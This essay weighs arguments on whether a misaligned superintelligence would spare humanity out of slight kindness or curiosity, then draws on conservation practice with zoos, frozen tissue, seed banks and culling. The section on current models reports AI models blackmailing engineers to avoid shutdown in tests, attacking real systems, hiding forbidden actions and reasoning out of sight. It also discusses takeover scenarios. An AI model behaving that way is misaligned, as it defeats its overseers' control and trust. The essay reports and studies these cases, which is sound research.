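Christiano acknowledged that a single case is weak evidence, but he thought the arguments that kindness would be rare were even weaker, because they rely on guesses about which minds a learning process tends to produce. It is reasonable to compare two poor sources of evidence this way.

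Humans, the single case, also vary more than Christiano's figure suggests. He thinks humans collectively give more than a millionth, but some people care a great deal about animals and others not at all. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that human kindness depends heavily on whom people include in their own group, and can easily be zero for everyone else. If a single AI took over, its values might resemble one person's more than the average of everybody's. An AI trained on the writing of millions of people might come closer to the average, but it might also behave like any one of them, depending on circumstances.

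### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to develop human kindness, because so much of it arose by accident. They set out a conjectural history in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their book's online supplement. Early humans needed to predict the behaviour of their allies and rivals. Brains are hard to predict, but each person could use their own similar brain as a model. Imagining another person's experience overlapped with having it, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe.

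Friendship, romantic love and love of family then blurred into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because evolution favored shortcuts when humans were not yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom it was advantageous to help. Cultural accidents also contributed. Christians' belief that God had made all human beings helped end slavery, and they are unsure whether people would have come to care about everyone without first holding some such belief.

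An AI cannot take the human shortcut to empathy, because it has no toes and no nerves that signal pain. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting an AI to have human feelings to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. A robot arm does the work of a biological arm with metal and electricity, so it doesn't need blood.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares similarly argues that kindness helped people form alliances, but that other traits could have served the same purpose, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily read. Even a mind that did adopt some of its allies' aims could differ from humans in how many it adopted, how soon it lost patience, and which kinds of cheating it reacted to. If enough of these details were different, humans might not recognise the result as kindness.

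Intelligent aliens might also lack kindness. They might have been good at mathematics before they formed large groups, and have evolved to favour each relative in exact proportion to the genes they share. Yudkowsky and Soares would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like humans. They think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI than in aliens.

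Christiano was not persuaded by an earlier version of this case, which by his count relied on about ten human peculiarities. He saw no argument that humans had been unusually lucky in any of them. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds would presumably have different accidents, some of which would make them kinder too. He also argued that the combined effects of many independent factors tend to average out, so minds should differ less in kindness than if it depended on a single factor.

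Whether he is right depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an even chance of being present in a given kind of mind. If any one of them is enough to produce some kindness, 1,023 out of 1,024 kinds of mind will have some. If kindness requires all ten, only one in 1,024 will have any.

Christiano assumes that the factors add together. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the opposite assumption, about culture at least. They say culture made people kinder only because of the detailed ways it interacted with human brains. But they are mainly explaining how people came to care about every sentient being, which is far more than the argument from conservation requires. Universal goodwill may have required a long series of accidents, but one or two of them might be enough to produce concern on the order of a billionth.

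Counting the accidents that made humans kind has another weakness, which affects both sides. Those accidents are not independent when we move from humans to AI. An AI has no body, relatives or tribal past, so it could lack every human cause of kindness at once. In that case, whether it cared about humans would depend on whether its training contained other causes of kindness.

Christiano thinks training would make an AI care slightly about humans, because developers train AI systems to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and put the systems in settings where people expect them to appear kind and where kindness to humans is usually useful. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky expects this training to produce the AI equivalent of "ice cream and condoms". Evolution gave people appetites that once led them to eat nourishing food and have children, but people now satisfy those appetites with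 desserts and contraceptive sex. An AI trained to please people might likewise find something it liked better than pleasing them. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had just explained how pressures weaker than those on AI systems left humans kind, even in circumstances very unlike those they evolved in.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to expect AIs to differ from the evolutionary story. Natural selection could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. But an AI learns the concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early, from vast amounts of human writing, while its motives are still forming, so training can attach its motives to those concepts directly. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and he finds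 it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would not come to care about humans just by understanding them. People sometimes adopt odd little aims from things they hear about, but in the supplement, they suggest that this is a human quirk, possibly connected with peer pressure. They add that an AI that picked up a little concern for every concept it met would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something also biased it towards the things people speak of fondly. Developers do try to create such a bias, so this objection is weaker than it first appears.

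### Training a system as it grows smarter

Christiano found one argument against his position compelling. Natural selection shaped human motives before humans were very clever. An ancestor who could not calculate when kindness would benefit them may have done better with a general tendency to be kind. People can now often make that calculation, but they have kept the tendency. If evolution had continued to shape humans just as strongly while they became intelligent, it might eventually have removed this tendency.

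AI developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable. A capable system can work out when considerate behaviour will earn a reward, so it no longer needs to care about people in order to treat them well at those moments. Further training could then gradually remove its concern for them.

Christiano thought training would eliminate an AI's kindness only if kindness was a handicap. An AI rewarded for helping customers loses little by wishing them well, but one rewarded for beating human opponents in negotiations might do better if it did not care what happened to them. He agreed that enough training on cases where kindness was a significant liability would eventually eliminate it.

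Training might not remove a slight concern for humans, because a motive that changes one decision in a billion would hardly affect an AI's score. But if the motive never affects the score, training doesn't maintain it either. One reader told Christiano that his arguments had made kindness among evolved aliens seem more likely, but still thought AIs unlikely to have it, for much the same reason he had found compelling.

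Selection could also continue after developers lost control. One participant in the later discussion imagined AIs building successors, with those best at seizing resources building the most. After many generations, the AIs would have whatever values had helped their predecessors multiply, and a slight concern for humans could easily disappear. It would last only if the AIs agreed early on to stop competing or one of them won quickly.

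Another participant replied that competition need not remove an AI's slight concern for humans. An AI that cared mainly about long-run power, and slightly about humans, could do whatever it needed to compete and act on its concern when that didn't weaken its position. This reply works if acting on the concern takes almost no resources, but fails if the competition is so close that sparing humans would make an AI lose.

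### Whether concern would survive reflection

Habryka doubts that a special regard for existing beings would survive reflection, even in an AI that began with real concern for people. If an AI cared about something like humans, he expects it would settle on an idealised version of them and find actual people a poor match. For a language model, the ideal might be minds much better than people at producing internet text, though he calls this example very speculative.

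Habryka said he meant a mind that keeps kindness as a goal but no longer thinks that caring for today's living beings fulfils it, perhaps because the mind has replaced confused notions such as "agent", "weak" and "preference".

Christiano replied that ignoring the difference between existing beings and possible ones is characteristic of utilitarians and very rare among other people. He added that this objection amounts to a claim about what humans would want after long thought, and that ordinary people would doubt that AI pessimists are experts on that.

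Greenblatt said Habryka's view seems to imply that if reflection removes any special regard for existing people, humans who thought for long enough would let humanity die out and use the resources for something else. He found this implausible. He could imagine ending surplus copies of himself to free resources, but partly because he would agree to it, and he expected to still want to keep alive anyone who did not want to die. He added that people would probably make trades and commitments before they finished reflecting, so preferences that later thought would have removed could still affect what happened. Similarly, an AI might keep protecting humans if it promised to early on and had some way of binding itself.

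In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes how reflection might destroy an AI's kindness. Suppose an AI behaves kindly only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Once it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it cannot see, or discard it altogether. It might also notice that it reasons coldly when thinking abstractly about strategy, decide that the cold reasoning is correct, and remove whatever made it kind.

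But one of Soares's own examples suggests that reflection can strengthen a slight concern as well as eliminate it. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking opponents may feel a faint doubt about it, and years later that doubt may outweigh the enjoyment. Soares concludes that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can lead to very different values. If so, it is hard to be confident that concern would survive reflection, or nearly certain that it would not.

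During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, because haphazard drives might commonly produce a preference about existing agents. He thought this argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. People might not welcome such treatment, but an AI that did this would not be indifferent to them.

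### Evidence from current models

Experiments on existing AI systems can show whether good behaviour trained in one setting carries over to another. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) then compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

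Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had nothing to gain, gave thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehaviour as much as the larger set had, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. They also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

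These results support Christiano's claim that AI training can contain causes of kindness, since teaching a model reasons in one setting changed what it did in a very different one. But they are only mildly encouraging. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct came from playing a learned character.

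OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Before the final stages of training, OpenAI trained a model on documents portraying AIs as either aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to trust any general rule about what carries over from such training.

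Later experience at Anthropic was also mixed. Lindsey (2026), whose team studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also warns that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their stated reasons may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

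In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned. evhub would probably choose what an older model, Claude 3 Opus, would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want, though it would be a close call. This is a personal judgement, and evhub remains very worried about future systems, but it suggests that evhub does not expect reflection to make a model lose everything people value.

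Carlsmith fairly complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. But Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. A model may behave well because it cares about people, because it is playing a character, or because good behaviour has always earned it rewards. These motives lead to the same behaviour in a conversation, but could lead to very different behaviour in an AI that no longer needed anyone's approval.

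The tests measure how often a model's good motives, whatever they are, outweigh its reasons to misbehave, not whether it cares slightly about humans. A model that blackmailed someone in one test out of five could still give human survival a weight of a millionth, which would be more than enough to preserve humanity by Greenblatt's figures, while a model that never misbehaved might give it no weight at all. No one has found a way to measure a motive that small in a current system, let alone in a superintelligence that will have gone through much more training and may have revised its own aims.

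An AI might also spare people without caring about them. Carlsmith hopes that developers can build systems that refuse certain actions, such as seizing power, whatever the consequences. These refusals would not have to come from human feelings, and he thinks this approach could tolerate more errors in an AI's other values. He acknowledges that an AI with ambitious aims might look for a plan that technically avoids the forbidden actions. For instance, it might refuse to kill anyone but still cover the world's farmland with solar panels.

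### Keeping humans for study

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still preserve them out of curiosity. Musk hopes that an AI that wants to understand the universe would do this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a similar idea from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI with a taste for simple explanations would love humans because humans are so good at finding them. Others expect an AI to keep people for their art.

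*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, tests this reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical objects, such as wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Even if it had an odd taste that only humans could satisfy, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person than to keep everyone else, and it would house the clones using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same argument applies to an AI that loves truth or beauty, even though those goals sound nicer.

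Expecting an AI to value human advice is a similar mistake. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a human and a computer playing chess together now do worse than the computer alone. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design many different AI minds, which could disagree with one another more than humans do and use less energy.

An AI would have more reason to keep humans for study than for advice, since it could not learn about humans by examining something else. But it could learn most of what it wanted without preserving humanity. It would already have an enormous amount of human writing, and it might be able to scan people's brains and simulate them. If it still wanted living subjects, it would not need eight billion. A random sample of about 10,000 people is normally enough to estimate how common a trait is to within one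 percentage point, and a larger population hardly changes the number required. Rare traits would require a larger sample, but eventually each additional person would teach the AI very little.

A more careful argument that an AI would preserve humans out of curiosity could draw on Krutilla's point about irreversible losses. An AI that doesn't yet know what it will want to find out has a reason not to destroy the only humans there are. This might well protect people while the AI's records were incomplete. Once it had recorded enough to recreate humans whenever it liked, it could keep the option of studying them without keeping any alive.

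Curiosity also gives an AI no reason to treat its subjects well. Farmers who want eggs and meat keep huge numbers of chickens, but they confine them in terrible conditions and have bred some with breasts so heavy that the birds cannot walk. People who try to improve those conditions do so because they care about chickens. An AI that wanted to know how societies collapse might keep humans so that it could make their societies collapse.

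## Zoos, frozen tissue and seed banks

In situ conservation protects a species in its habitat, while ex situ conservation keeps it elsewhere, as captive animals in a zoo, living plants in a botanic garden, frozen cells or stored seeds. Ex situ methods usually cost less than protecting a wild population, but they preserve less. An AI that cared slightly about humans might also preserve only part of humanity, such as a small population in a reserve or a set of stored brain scans, so what happens to species kept ex situ is relevant to what humans could expect.

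Some species have no wild population left, and the Red List classes them as extinct in the wild. Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Extinct in the Wild*, traced 95 species (52 animals and 43 plants) that had depended entirely on human care at some point since 1950. By 2022, 12 had wild populations again, 11 had gone extinct, and 72 still existed only in human care.

These species came into care in different ways. Conservationists took in the two Christmas Island lizard species to save them. In 1925, collectors took 17 Socorro doves from an island off Mexico to a bird keeper in California, decades before the species began to decline. Plant collectors took two southern African cycads for the ornamental trade until none remained in the wild.

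### Animals in zoos

Conde, Flesness and colleagues report in *An Emerging Role of Zoos to Conserve Biodiversity* that about one in seven threatened species of land vertebrate has members in captivity. Most zoo animals belong to species that are not threatened. *Zoos through the Lens of the IUCN Red List* counted 3,955 species of land vertebrates in 837 zoos in 2011, of which 691 were threatened. Zoos depend partly on ticket sales, and the animals that visitors want to see are often not the rarest.

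Keeping a species in zoos is much cheaper than protecting its habitat. A 2015 study estimated both costs for 841 endangered vertebrates that each survive at a single site. According to the IUCN's Conservation Planning Specialist Group, the study found that protecting their habitats would cost over $1 billion a year, or about $1.3 million per species. Backup populations in zoos would cost $160 million, or about $190,000 per species, roughly a seventh as much. The researchers wanted zoos to supplement habitat protection, not replace it.

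A zoo keeps living animals that can breed, but a small captive population gradually loses genetic diversity even if its numbers never fall. Each animal carries two copies of most genes, so a population of N animals has 2N copies. The next generation inherits its copies from these more or less at random. Any two copies in the new generation therefore have a chance of 1/(2N) of coming from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Geneticists measure diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, so diversity falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation. After t generations, the share that remains is:

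(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

With N = 50, the population loses 1% of its remaining diversity each generation. That is hardly noticeable over ten generations, but the Socorro dove has spent about 37 generations in human care.

| Breeding animals (N) | Lost in one generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 37 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 85% | 99% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

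New mutations replace some of the loss, but far too slowly to make much difference over a century.

N in this formula is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that pass on their genes. Many zoo animals never breed, and a few breed a lot. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that the effective size of captive populations of threatened animals averages 26% of their actual size. Species360's *Why Data Matters for Saving Species* counts about 200 Socorro doves at around 50 institutions. At that ratio their effective size would be 52, almost the same as in the middle row of the table. The doves have probably lost more than 31% of their diversity, since the captive population began with only 17 birds.

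Geneticists recommend an effective size of at least 500 for a population that cannot take in new animals from the wild, which at the same ratio means about 1,900 animals. Smith and colleagues found that 80% of the captive animal populations they had figures for fell short of this, and half had fewer than 500 animals in total. Biologists also recommend collecting at least 30 to 50 individuals to capture most of a species' diversity, but eight of the 13 animal populations with good records began with fewer than 30, and at least seven plant species began with one.

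Zoos can slow the loss by managing all their animals of a species as one population. *Applying the zoo model to conservation of threatened exceptional plant species* describes how zoos realised, more than three decades ago, that most of their breeding programmes were unsustainable. They began recording every animal's ancestry in shared studbooks, so that coordinators could recommend which animals should breed and which should move to another zoo. Pairing animals with few relatives raises the population's effective size without adding animals.

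In practice, zoos often don't follow breeding recommendations. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of North American programmes which found that zoos carried out 57% of the recommended transfers and only 20% of the recommended pairings. Many zoo populations are also ageing. Scientific Frontline (2026) describes a study of zoo mammals in which the proportion of females that were breeding had fallen by 49% in North America and 68% in Europe. Some populations had no females left that could reproduce.

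Captive populations also slowly adapt to life in a zoo, because the animals that cope best with enclosures and keepers tend to leave more offspring. Large, diverse populations adapt faster because selection has more variation to work on. A zoo that protects its animals from genetic loss may therefore make them less like their wild ancestors. The wild habitat also keeps changing, so even an unaltered animal might no longer suit it.

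Some species have nevertheless returned to the wild. In 1987, biologists caught the last wild California condor, leaving all 27 surviving birds in captivity. Zoos bred them, and releases began in 1992. *Researchers urge more prominent role for zoos* (2011) credits captive breeding with lowering the risk category of both the condor and Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Asian steppe. The European bison has recovered further and is no longer classified as threatened. More than 9,000 Père David's deer live across their former range in China, although they are not all equally wild.

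Other species have no safe home to return to. Conservationists have returned ten species of Polynesian tree snail to their islands, where a predatory flatworm that people introduced still threatens them. Guam remains so dangerous for the Guam kingfisher that its keepers have considered releasing it on a different Pacific island. Captivity also sometimes fails to save a species. The Catarina pupfish, a small Mexican fish, survived in aquariums after its wild population disappeared, but then died out there too.

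### Frozen cells and embryos

Frozen cells don't reproduce, so they don't lose genetic diversity over generations as captive animals do. The best-known collection is San Diego's Frozen Zoo, which keeps living cells from many species in liquid nitrogen. A vial takes up far less space than an animal and needs no feeding, but it preserves mostly genes and nothing that a young animal learns from its parents. The cells also cannot grow into an animal without an egg and, in mammals, a womb.

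Stored cells have already helped two species that still had living populations. Breeders rebuilt the black-footed ferret population from seven animals. In 2020, scientists used cells from the Frozen Zoo to clone an eighth ferret, which had died in 1988 and left no living descendants. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, never bred, but a later clone of the same animal gave birth in 2024. Also in 2020, a domestic mare gave birth to a Przewalski's horse cloned from cells frozen in San Diego 40 years earlier.

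Lean, Latham and colleagues cite the ferret in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* as a case in which cloning restored lost diversity to a surviving lineage. This is much easier than bringing back a species, because the clones had living members of their own species to breed with and close relatives to carry the pregnancies.

The northern white rhino is a harder case because only two remain. Najin and her daughter Fatu live at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya, and neither can carry a calf. Scientists collect eggs from one of them and fertilise them with sperm frozen before the last male died. They keep the embryos at −196 °C in Berlin and Cremona (Max Delbrück Center, *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo*) and plan to use southern white rhinos, a closely related subspecies, as surrogate mothers.

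The team first tried the procedure with a southern white rhino embryo. In September 2023, this produced the first rhino pregnancy from in vitro fertilisation. After 70 days, the male fetus was healthy and 6.4 centimetres long. The surrogate then died of an infection that followed heavy rain.

No transfer of a northern white rhino embryo has yet led to a lasting pregnancy. BioRescue, the consortium that runs the programme, tried in July 2024, December 2024 and May 2025. IFLScience's *New embryo created from last surviving members* reports that three more attempts in the second half of 2025 also failed, and that 39 embryos have been created so far. Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reported in April that two more southern white females had joined the programme as potential surrogates.

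Even if all 39 embryos became healthy calves, they would share one genetic mother, so they would all be siblings or half-siblings. Calves born after Najin and Fatu die would have no northern white rhinos to learn from. Southern white rhinos could presumably teach them much of what they needed, but any behaviour distinctive to northern white rhinos might disappear.

Scientists have cloned an extinct animal, the bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees. The last bucardo, a female, died in 2000. Anushka Patel, writing in a student journal, recounts that scientists implanted 57 cloned embryos in surrogates. Seven became pregnant and one gave birth, in 2003, but the newborn had a defective lung and died within ten minutes. Even a healthy clone would have been female, with no male bucardo to breed with.

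### Colossal's dire wolves

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had resurrected the dire wolf, a large predator that died out about 10,000 years ago. The company had no living dire wolf cells to clone, so it identified genes in dire wolf remains and made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolves, as Lean and colleagues describe.

These animals are much closer to lookalikes than to a restored species. Dire wolves differed from grey wolves at far more than 20 places in their DNA, and all the DNA Colossal left unedited came from grey wolves. Lean and colleagues report a consensus that this kind of editing does not recreate an extinct species.

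Someone who classifies animals by their appearance or by their role in nature could still call them dire wolves. That approach is reasonable for some conservation projects. If an island's plants need a tortoise to spread their seeds, a similar tortoise may be able to replace one that died out, but this does nothing for the extinct tortoise. Lean and colleagues allow that people could argue that cloning enough varied individuals from the lost population would be a true de-extinction. That requires somebody to have stored the cells while the animals were alive.

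### Seeds

A seed is easier to store than a rhino embryo and far easier to grow into an organism, because it already contains a complete young plant. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, has kept backups of other seed collections since 2008. It held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples in October, including 773 from Ukraine.

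The Svalbard Global Seed Vault protects crops much more than wild plants. It listed 6,536 species early in 2026, with over 200 samples per species on average. Much of its collection consists of varieties of food plants, such as thousands of kinds of wheat and rice.

Storing seeds costs very little. The *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic genebank that manages the deposits, gives total costs for the year as 3.8 million Swedish kronor, or about 30 US cents per sample and $60 per species. This leaves out the building and the work of growing the seeds, but the full cost would have to be thousands of times higher than $60 per species to match the cost of keeping a vertebrate species in zoos.

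The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) has already had to rely on the vault. It kept a large collection near Aleppo in Syria, and had sent copies to Svalbard before the civil war cut its staff off from the originals. In 2015, 2017 and 2019, it withdrew a total of about 116,000 samples and grew them in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild its collection. It then sent new seeds back, and by the end of 2025 the vault held 124,658 ICARDA samples. Other genebanks have withdrawn only ten samples to grow new seed.

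The vault kept the seeds safe, as its founders intended, but ICARDA did most of the work of restoring the collection. It still had scientists, land and money after losing its building, and plant breeders wanted the seeds. If the war had destroyed ICARDA as well as its collection, the seeds in Svalbard would have been just as safe, but someone else would have had to decide to open the boxes.

Seeds don't last forever either, though many can stay viable for decades and some potentially for hundreds of years. In 2020, NordGen began an experiment on how long seeds of 14 crops survive in the vault. Researchers will test identical samples every ten years for a century, starting in 2030. Some of the vault's seeds are already getting old, and NordGen warns that genebanks will eventually have to replace them. Many of the poorer genebanks needed outside funding just to make their first deposit.

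Some plants cannot be stored this way. Botanists call a species "exceptional" if it produces no seeds or its seeds do not survive in a seed bank. About a third of the known exceptional species are threatened, according to *Using pedigree tracking of the ex situ metacollection of Amorphophallus titanum (Araceae)*. Botanic gardens have to keep these species as living plants, which exposes them to the same genetic losses as zoo animals.

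Living collections can start from a few individuals. *Halfway Through Ex Situ Population Genetic Lifespan* describes *Cochlearia polonica*, a Polish plant that lost its only native site when people drained the area. A garden population that began with a few plants in the late 1980s grew to about 100 by the end of 1994. In 1970, botanists had also moved about a dozen plants to another spring. That population grew to around 30,000 but has since fallen to 1,500, and most plants later introduced at other sites disappeared within a few years.

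Most plant species that survive only in human care could probably be stored in seed banks, but dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of these 39 species. Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to predict whether the seeds would tolerate the drying that storage requires, and 31 of the 35 species they could assess probably would.

### Who restores the species

The cheaper forms of preservation save money by leaving work for later. A species in a protected habitat needs continuing protection, but it doesn't have to be reintroduced. Returning a zoo population to the wild requires a safe habitat and people to release the animals. Restoring a species from frozen cells requires a successful pregnancy before any of that can happen.

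| What people keep | Yearly cost per species | What restoring the species requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wild population in its habitat | About $1.3 million (vertebrates) | Nothing further |
| Captive animals | About $190,000 (vertebrates) | A safe habitat and a release programme |
| Frozen cells or embryos | Low, for storage alone | Eggs, surrogates, repeated attempts, then a safe habitat |
| Seeds | About $60 (Svalbard's running costs) | Land and people to grow them |

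Cost is an imperfect guide to how hard restoration will be. Seeds are the cheapest item in the table, yet farmers grow plants from seed every spring. But stored seeds, like frozen cells, restore nothing until someone decides to use them.

Species kept this way may never be returned to the wild. In 2022, 72 species existed only in human care, and nobody had ever tried to return 41 of them. People had tried with two-thirds of the animals but fewer than a quarter of the plants. This fits the pattern, since plants usually take less effort to keep. People also tend to care less about plants, which could explain the difference too. For some species, people have lost the knowledge they would need. Seven species of *Brugmansia*, South American shrubs with large hanging flowers, survive in gardens, but nobody knows exactly where they used to grow.

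Custodians can make restoration easier for whoever comes later. NordGen has been labelling the vault's boxes with strips of nanofilm that give details of the seeds inside, in case other records disappear. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, which runs the Frozen Zoo, is working with Species360 to add frozen samples to the database that zoos use for their living animals. No global system has connected the two before, so a breeder looking for a lost bloodline could easily have missed the vial that contained it.

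These measures help only if someone later wants to restore the species. If a misaligned AI stored humans in some inactive form, the decision to restore them would probably be its own, and it might care enough to keep them in storage but not enough to bring them back.

### Whether a backup weakens protection

A stored copy could also harm a species by making its loss in the wild seem less serious. Lean and colleagues call this a moral hazard, which occurs when people behave less responsibly because they expect a new technology or policy to reduce the consequences. Conservationists often argue that extinction is irreversible, and this argument is less persuasive if people think a laboratory can bring species back. Nautilus' *Is Talking About De-Extinction a Moral Hazard?* reports that, in interviews with many conservation biologists, an overwhelming majority were worried about this.

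They had an example within two days of Colossal's announcement, when the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, cited the dire wolves to justify weakening environmental protection. He said people could "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". Burgum found the argument useful, but he may well have wanted weaker rules anyway.

Lean and colleagues tested the idea on 363 Americans. Each participant read about a large infrastructure project that would wipe out either the dusky gopher frog or the salt marsh harvest mouse. The company promised to make up for the extinction, in one version by recreating the species through genetic engineering and in the other by conserving other species. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the extinction was bad, that it was justified, and that the company had made amends.

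Promising de-extinction made no detectable difference to these judgements. But among people who received the promise, those who thought de-extinction could succeed were more likely to consider the extinction justified and to accept further extinctions. The correlations were medium to large by the usual standards of psychology.

The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because both versions of the experiment offered compensation. A promise to recreate the frog made people no more willing to accept its extinction than a promise to help other animals did, but the experiment didn't test whether either promise made them more willing than no promise would have. The correlation is also ambiguous, because confidence in the technology may make people more willing to accept an extinction, or people who favour the project may persuade themselves that the technology will work.

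Research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate or removal of carbon dioxide from the air, suggests something similar. Most of the studies that Lean and colleagues review found that hearing about geoengineering did not weaken people's support for cutting emissions, and some found that it strengthened their support. A few found that it weakened support. All this evidence is about public opinion, but the decision to let a species go extinct usually belongs to an official or a company with something to gain.

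Kwon, in *Study*, reports on 2017 research that found de-extinction could divert resources from living species that need them. A conservation agency with a fixed budget would have to pay for the care of resurrected animals by spending less on something else.

There is little direct evidence that ordinary zoos and seed banks make people neglect wild populations. The Bramble Cay melomys had no captive colony, and nobody protected the wild animals either. If people already neglect a wild population, keeping a backup can't reduce its protection much.

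Genetic engineering cannot bring back the gopher frog today, although some people expect it to. A superintelligence might correctly expect to recreate humans from its records, so it might not keep any alive even if it were curious about them or slightly concerned for them.

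## What would count as preserving humanity

A superintelligence could keep a library of brain scans, a village of healthy people or all eight billion of us, and in each case it would have preserved something human. The argument from conservation needs it to preserve something that people have reason to want. At least five things could survive or disappear separately:

- the human species
- the people now alive
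- their bodies, as opposed to copies of them
- their societies
- their control over their own future

Animal conservation can preserve a species' genes without preserving its individual members. When scientists cloned a black-footed ferret that had died in 1988, the species regained genes it had lost, but the cloning did not bring the original ferret back to life.

Conservationists mainly protect species. They look after individual animals when the species needs them, and sometimes kill animals to help a rarer species. They prefer living animals to frozen cells, which they accept as a backup. Animal societies can survive in a well-protected habitat, where the young learn from their elders, but captivity often breaks them up. Wild animals also choose where to feed and whom to mate with, within boundaries that people set and can change.

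### Killing some animals to save others

In 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Barred owls have spread from eastern North America to the forests of the Pacific coast, where they push out the much rarer spotted owl. In October 2025, the Senate voted down an attempt to block the plan. The plan favors spotted owls because they are rare, though a barred owl presumably loses as much by dying as a spotted owl does.

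Europeans have likewise killed ruddy ducks to protect white-headed ducks, and grey squirrels to protect red ones. Animal Ethics, an organisation that advocates for individual animals, objects to both practices in *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species*, arguing that a species has no well-being of its own, so a world with few or no white-headed ducks is not morally worse than one with many.

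Many conservation scientists disagree with critics of killing animals, and *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* collects their replies. In one, Hayward and colleagues accept concern for individual animals only where it is consistent with protecting native biodiversity across whole landscapes. *Individuals Matter*, a paper on zoos, describes this as the traditional view in conservation, which gives species and ecosystems more moral value than their individual members.

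*Consequences Matter* replies that conservationists increasingly look for alternatives to killing and try to minimise the harm they do. An AI with the same priorities might treat people gently but still let most of them die.

### Leopold's heirs and Tom Regan

The ecologist Aldo Leopold wrote conservation's best-known moral rule, that an act is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...". By this community he meant the animals, plants, soil and water of a place. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation* (1980) that, under this rule, killing a white-tailed deer may be a duty where deer are so numerous that they damage their surroundings, while a lynx deserves special care because lynxes are rare. He compared the community to a human body, which exercise makes healthier even though it strains some parts and wears out cells faster.

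Leopold hunted all his life, and Callicott found him indifferent to the suffering of farm animals. Callicott wrote in *The land ethic* that conservationists as such are not concerned about the pain or death of individual animals.

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan thought this was a serious mistake. *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012) reproduces a passage from *The Case for Animal Rights* in which he supports efforts to save endangered animals, but only because each animal has a right not to have people destroy its home or sell its carcass. That right does not depend on how many others of its kind exist. He feared that campaigns for rare species would teach people that trapping common animals was acceptable.

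Callicott's theory would also sometimes permit people to cull one another, as it permits them to cull deer, because humans belong to the biotic community too. Regan called this "environmental fascism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, Callicott has since revised his position and now holds that individuals as well as communities have value in themselves.

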